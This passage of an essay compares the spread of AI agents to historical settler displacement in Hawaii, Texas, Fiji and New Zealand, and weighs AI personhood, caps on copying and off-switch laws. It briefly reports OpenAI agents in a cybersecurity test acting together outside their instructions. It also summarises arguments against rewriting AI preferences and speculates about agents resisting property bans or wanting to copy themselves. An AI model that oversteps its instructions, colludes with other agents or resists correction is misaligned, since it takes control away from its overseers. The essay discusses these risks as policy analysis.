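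If these arguments are right, a permanent ban on AI votes could wrong a large population, and equal votes could leave humans powerless. Humans and AIs would both have a case, as the long-settled population and the newcomers' children did in Estonia and New Caledonia. The simplest way to avoid the conflict is not to build systems that would qualify as persons, but companies would need to know which systems those are.

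### Drift or resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios leave out politics. In his reading of Kulveit and colleagues, every change leads to further loss of human control, and nothing along the way makes people push back. He thinks people respond to what they believe is coming as well as to what has already happened, so the fear of AI could cause upheaval before AI itself does. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", after the technological singularity, the supposed point at which AI progress would become explosive.

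Jedlička expects that people whose jobs and investments depend on AI will defend it, while those who have lost work or independence will organise against it. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He also mentions the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. He thinks skilled professionals may organise better than earlier displaced workers did. He also expects countries to respond differently, since the European Union regulates AI and employment more strictly than the United States, and China's government controls both companies and public debate.

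Jedlička is right that incumbents seldom accept displacement quietly. Māori leaders formed an alliance against land sales within twenty years of the Treaty of Waitangi, and Kanak protests stopped a change to the voting roll in 2024. But resistance often failed or came too late, and Jedlička notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were usually short-lived. Screenwriters won limits on AI in their contract because the studios still needed them. Future protesters may have less to bargain with, so the outcome depends partly on whether people organise while their work is still hard to replace.

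## Where the comparison with AI agents holds and where it fails

How much time people would have to organise against displacement by AI depends on how closely it would resemble earlier displacements. Writers who liken AI to colonists usually compare the two as a whole. Lobo, in *The Silicon Conquistadors*, thinks humanity is as vulnerable as the Aztecs or the Māori were just before Europeans arrived. He quotes a book by former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and two co-authors, which likens AI to conquistadors reaching a shore. Some features of the history fit AI agents well and others badly, so it helps to test them one at a time. Unattributed claims about AI below are inferences from the history.

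### Speed

A human population that grows by 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double. A thousand AI agents would number about 8.4 billion, roughly the number of people alive, after 23 doublings. How quickly the agents double depends on how fast companies add chips and how well they use them.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives two possible growth rates in November 2026 entries of its *Data Insights*. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold.

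A thousand agents is also far too low a starting point. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that OpenAI's hardware could do the work of about 7 million people on tasks that AI could already perform. OpenAI's models produced roughly 19 trillion tokens (chunks of text) each day. If a person thinks through 240,000 tokens in a working day, that output equals 80 million workers. But GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needed far more tokens than that to match a day of human software work, so a second method based on its token use gave 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI gave a range of 400,000 to about 300 million.

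| Agents at the start | Doublings to reach 8 billion | Years at 2.6-fold growth | Years at 4.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 17 | 10 |
| 400,000 | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| 7 million | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 300 million | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The last three rows count only OpenAI. Adding other companies would shorten the times, while a slowdown in chip production would lengthen them. Eight billion such workers couldn't do everything eight billion people do, because the estimate covers only tasks that AI can perform.

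Even the slower rate is much faster than that of any settlement. Over a four-year election cycle, capacity would grow 46-fold at the slower rate and about 450-fold at the faster one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour, and argues that people and their institutions cannot speed up to match. It imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years, which would have left President Kennedy 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum over Cuba.

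Speed may also help incumbents. Hopkins's study of American reactions to immigration suggests that sudden change is harder to miss than slow settlement, so people might resist AI agents earlier than they resisted settlers. But they would have less time to succeed.

### Chips and power instead of farmland

Settlers took farmland that the incumbents lived on, whereas agents need chips and electricity. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes AI capacity as increasingly constrained by available power. The firm replays real programming sessions on a set of chips to find how many agents they can serve at once, then divides that number by the power the chips use. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system serves 61,400 agents per megawatt at the slowest speed tested, compared with 2,600 for its older H200.

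At the newer rate, eight billion agents working at once would need about 130 gigawatts, roughly 4 per cent of the world's average electricity output. On the older chips they would need over 3,000 gigawatts, most of what the world generates. These figures exclude cooling and other equipment, and agents that run larger models would use more. But power alone probably won't keep the number of agents below the number of people for long.

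AI agents that run in large data centres are easier to count than settlers were. Squatters could cross the line that Britain drew in 1763 unnoticed, but a data centre that uses hundreds of megawatts needs a building permit and a connection to the grid. Governments could therefore limit the number of agents on their own territory more easily than Mexico could limit colonists in Texas.

Permits like those on India's Inner Line control who enters a territory, but an agent in a data centre abroad can compete for office jobs there without entering. Harari raised a legal version of this problem at Davos, according to The Christian Post's *Historian warns AI will take over religion, law*, when he asked what a country that refuses to recognise AI systems as persons would do if the United States recognised millions of them.

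### Who owns the agents

The American colonists in Texas farmed for themselves, but most AI agents work for a company or user who keeps what they produce. Hawaii is therefore a closer precedent. Its plantation workers had almost no political rights, and their labour made the planters rich enough to help bring down the monarchy.

Executives' forecasts fit this pattern. Firstpost's *100 AI agents per worker* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, imagines the company in ten years with 75,000 employees and 7.5 million agents. Bloomberg's *Palantir CEO Says AI to Make Large-Scale Immigration Obsolete* (2026) reports that Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, said AI will displace so many jobs that countries will no longer need mass immigration. He expects enough jobs to remain for citizens, especially those with vocational training. But an employer who can replace migrants with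 agents can often replace citizens in the same way. Hawaii's planters could likewise do without Native workers once they could import others.

The precedent is also limited because the plantation workers' children became citizens and helped to vote the planters' party out of power. Copies of an AI agent don't become citizens, so their owners' advantage would not end in a generation unless the law or the market ended it.

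### Displacement without votes or property

As long as agents cannot vote or own anything, they can displace people only through their owners or through competition. Competition alone could take away people's incomes. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that GPT-5 could do, for $1 to $10, some programming tasks that would take an engineer an hour and cost $50 to $100.

Giving agents property might change less than it seems. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025) compares humanity's possible future to that of the landowning aristocracy, whose share of wealth and power fell during the Industrial Revolution while many of its members still prospered. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in reply that the aristocracy's share fell because other people earned wages. He expects AI systems' wages to fall to the bare cost of running them because anyone could make so many copies, whereas humans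 start with all the wealth.

Shulman and Bostrom also expect machine wages to fall in this way, perhaps too low for a person to live on. If they and Finnveden are right, independent agents would stay poor, and so would people who had to compete with them and had only their labor to sell. The owners of chips and land would gain the most, as the planters did.

Companies might still want legal personhood for agents because it could protect the owners. Claudio Zucca argues, in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), that owners could split their business among many AI entities with very little money in each, since creating them costs almost nothing. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and one of them causes a $1 million loss. The victim can claim against everything the company owns. If each agent were a separate legal person with $1,000, the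 victim might recover only $1,000. Settlers gained power by holding titles in their own names, but the greater danger with AI may be that owners avoid responsibility by doing business in their agents' names.

### Who would supply the force

In most earlier cases, including New Zealand and Hawaii, armed force backed the lawful steps. Companies that run AI agents have no army, but they don't need one while governments enforce contracts and property titles. If agents take over a town's office work and families can no longer pay their mortgages, the local police will evict those families under laws that their representatives passed.

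Those families are better off than Māori were in the 1860s, because voters can change what the police enforce, as long as the police and army obey the elected government.

An obvious safety rule, forbidding agents to use force, steal or commit fraud, would not be enough to prevent displacement by numbers, which can result from many acts that each wrong nobody. The rule would have prohibited the coup in Hawaii and the cheating of many Native American landowners, but not the sugar treaty, most of the labour contracts, or the purchase of Māori shares one owner at a time. Suppose that every year firms move 5 per cent of the remaining paid work from people to agents, always with proper notice and at a lower price to customers. People would do less than half of the work after 14 years and a tenth of it after 45, though no decision would have broken the rule.

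*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report for organisations that use AI agents, reaches a similar conclusion. It adds that market forces do little to check the process, because businesses barely treat losses such as the dignity of work as risks. The report argues this point but does not measure these effects, which it leaves outside its scope.

To catch displacement by numbers, a rule would have to limit a total, such as the share of public decisions that no person reviews. Someone would have to choose the limit and keep count of the total, and the rule would sometimes stop a firm that had done nothing wrong.

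### Trained aims

Developers have more control over AI agents than any sponsor of settlers had over colonists, because they train an agent's aims and can retrain every copy. Mexico, by contrast, could not choose what its colonists wanted. But training is imperfect. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test acted together outside their instructions.

Copies of a model also share its faults, and Zucca warns that a single defect can cause harm across every entity that runs on that model. The colonists in Texas disagreed for years about independence, whereas a million copies of one model might all fail in the same way on the same day. But a developer who finds the fault in one copy can correct it in all of them.

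Harari's worry about the loyalty of "AI immigrants" is mainly about their owners. An agent that faithfully follows a foreign company's instructions is loyal to that company, which would concern the country where it works. Better training wouldn't solve this, because it would make the agent more useful to its owner.

### Humans as the sponsor

People now own the chips, hold all the votes and write the laws, so their position is closer to Mexico's in 1823 than to the Aztecs'. Mexico left enforcement to officials who had reasons to be lax, and it acted too late. Governments could repeat either mistake with AI, for example by relying on companies to report how many agents they run, or by waiting to set limits until firms cannot operate without the agents.

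A few companies are inviting AI agents in by building them, and most people have no direct say in it. In that respect most of the public resembles the Native peoples of Texas, whose land Mexico granted to colonists without asking them. Lobo also points out that colonisers found local people who gained by collaborating, and expects some people to use AI to take freedoms from others.

### Whether the comparison gives software human motives

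Critics object that colonial comparisons attribute human motives to software. Conquistadors wanted gold and settlers wanted farms, but an AI model does not want land and acts only when someone gives it a task. On this view, any harm comes from what people choose to do with AI or fail to foresee.

The objection is strong against the comparison with conquistadors. Lobo himself accepts that AI would feel nothing towards humans, though he thinks it could still harm them. The objection is much weaker against displacement by numbers, which never required newcomers to want power. The Indian workers who came to Fiji wanted a living, and Britain and the sugar company had their own reasons for bringing them. An agent that pursues a goal over many steps also makes choices that nobody specifically requested, so waiting for a task protects people less than it seems to.

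### If some agents matter morally

Most of the historical safeguards limited how many newcomers could come, what they could own or whether they could vote. If AI agents have no moral status, similar limits on them wrong nobody. Calling agents immigrants would then be misleading. It would invite sympathy for a company's products and give the language of invasion to people who already fear human immigrants.

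*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that giving today's leading AI systems personhood would be "both unjustified and disastrous". It argues that human-like rights require consciousness, which current artificial neural networks are unlikely to have because of how they are built. It adds that even a conscious system would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that the swarm-like way leading systems now work makes this problem worse. Cody Maynard, who sponsored a bill against AI personhood in Oklahoma, told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer (*States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Straight Arrow News).

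If some agents do matter morally, limits on their numbers or votes could repeat past exclusions, as Shulman and Bostrom warn. Having stronger duties to one's own community may not justify such limits, because an AI assistant can be more closely involved in someone's life than a stranger on another continent.

Barnett imagines parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them and rewrite the child's preferences whenever they conflict with the parents' own. Most people would find that horrifying, and he asks why they accept the same treatment of AI. His example is persuasive only if an AI agent has interests like a child's, which Hoel and Aguirre deny.

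Nobody can yet settle whether AI agents have moral status, but legislators are already answering the question. Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI consciousness by 94 votes to 2, although the AI company Anthropic calls its own model's moral status "deeply uncertain". The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) goes too far in arguing that such laws close the question permanently, since legislatures can repeal them. But the agents these laws exclude could not vote for legislators who would do so.

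The dilemma is less severe with agents than with settlers, because a limit on immigration stops existing people from moving, whereas a limit on copying mostly prevents new agents from being created. That seems to wrong no one, except perhaps an agent that wants to copy itself. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could produce a baby every few minutes, governments would ration births or require parents to post a bond for each child's support. Capping the number of agents early would therefore be much easier to justify morally than deleting agents later to meet a cap.

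Shutting down a dangerous agent raises a similar issue. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues that American law could require an off-switch even for AI systems with fundamental rights, provided that it suspended them and stored their weights and state so they could be restarted. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Suspending an agent forever would be much the same as deleting it, so the periodic safety reviews the paper proposes are essential.

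### Which safeguards could transfer

| Past safeguard | Version for AI agents | What it would miss | Cost if some agents matter morally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiji's ban on selling customary land | No AI system may own property | A company can own both the land and the agents | Agents could not keep what they earn |
| Åland's five-year wait for a vote | Agents vote only after some years | Numbers could grow 100-fold to 2,000-fold while they wait | Low |
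| India's entry permits | A cap on copies or on chips | Agents that run abroad | Low for agents nobody has made yet, high if it means deletion |
| Lebanon's fixed shares of seats | Humans keep a set share of votes | Owners' money and lobbying | Unequal votes that are hard to end |
| Åland's veto over changes to its rules | People must approve any new rights for agents | Governments that ignore the veto | Agents depend on others' consent |

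American states have gone furthest with membership rules. Some already ban AI personhood. Ohio is considering a bill that would also stop AI systems from acting as a spouse, a manager or a property owner, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. The bill, *H. B. No. 469*, would declare AI systems "nonsentient" by law. The property ban resembles Fiji's land rule, but it could also give agents a reason to resist, if Salib and Goldstein are right. That risk matters only if agents come to have lasting goals of their own.

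Fixed shares could require less sacrifice with AI than they have in Lebanon. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds, and giving humans 0.01 per cent and digital minds the rest. They suggest that the 0.01 per cent share might be more than 90 per cent as good for people as having everything, because digital minds could make the world much richer. That assumes enormous growth, and that the digital minds respect the agreement while controlling the other 99.99 per cent.

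None of the safeguards in the table would have helped Native Hawaiians much, because the imported workers already lacked votes and mostly lacked land. Limiting the planters' own political power might have helped. The equivalent for AI would apply to the agents' owners, for example through limits on political spending, taxes on the profits that agents earn, and full liability for the harm agents cause. A proposed Kentucky law would take a small step in this direction by confirming that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

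Rules for owners restrict companies and don't settle the agents' own status, so governments could adopt them without first deciding whether agents matter morally. But heavy taxes or liability could slow useful services or push companies to run their agents from countries with weaker rules. Owners would also have the money and the motive to fight the rules.
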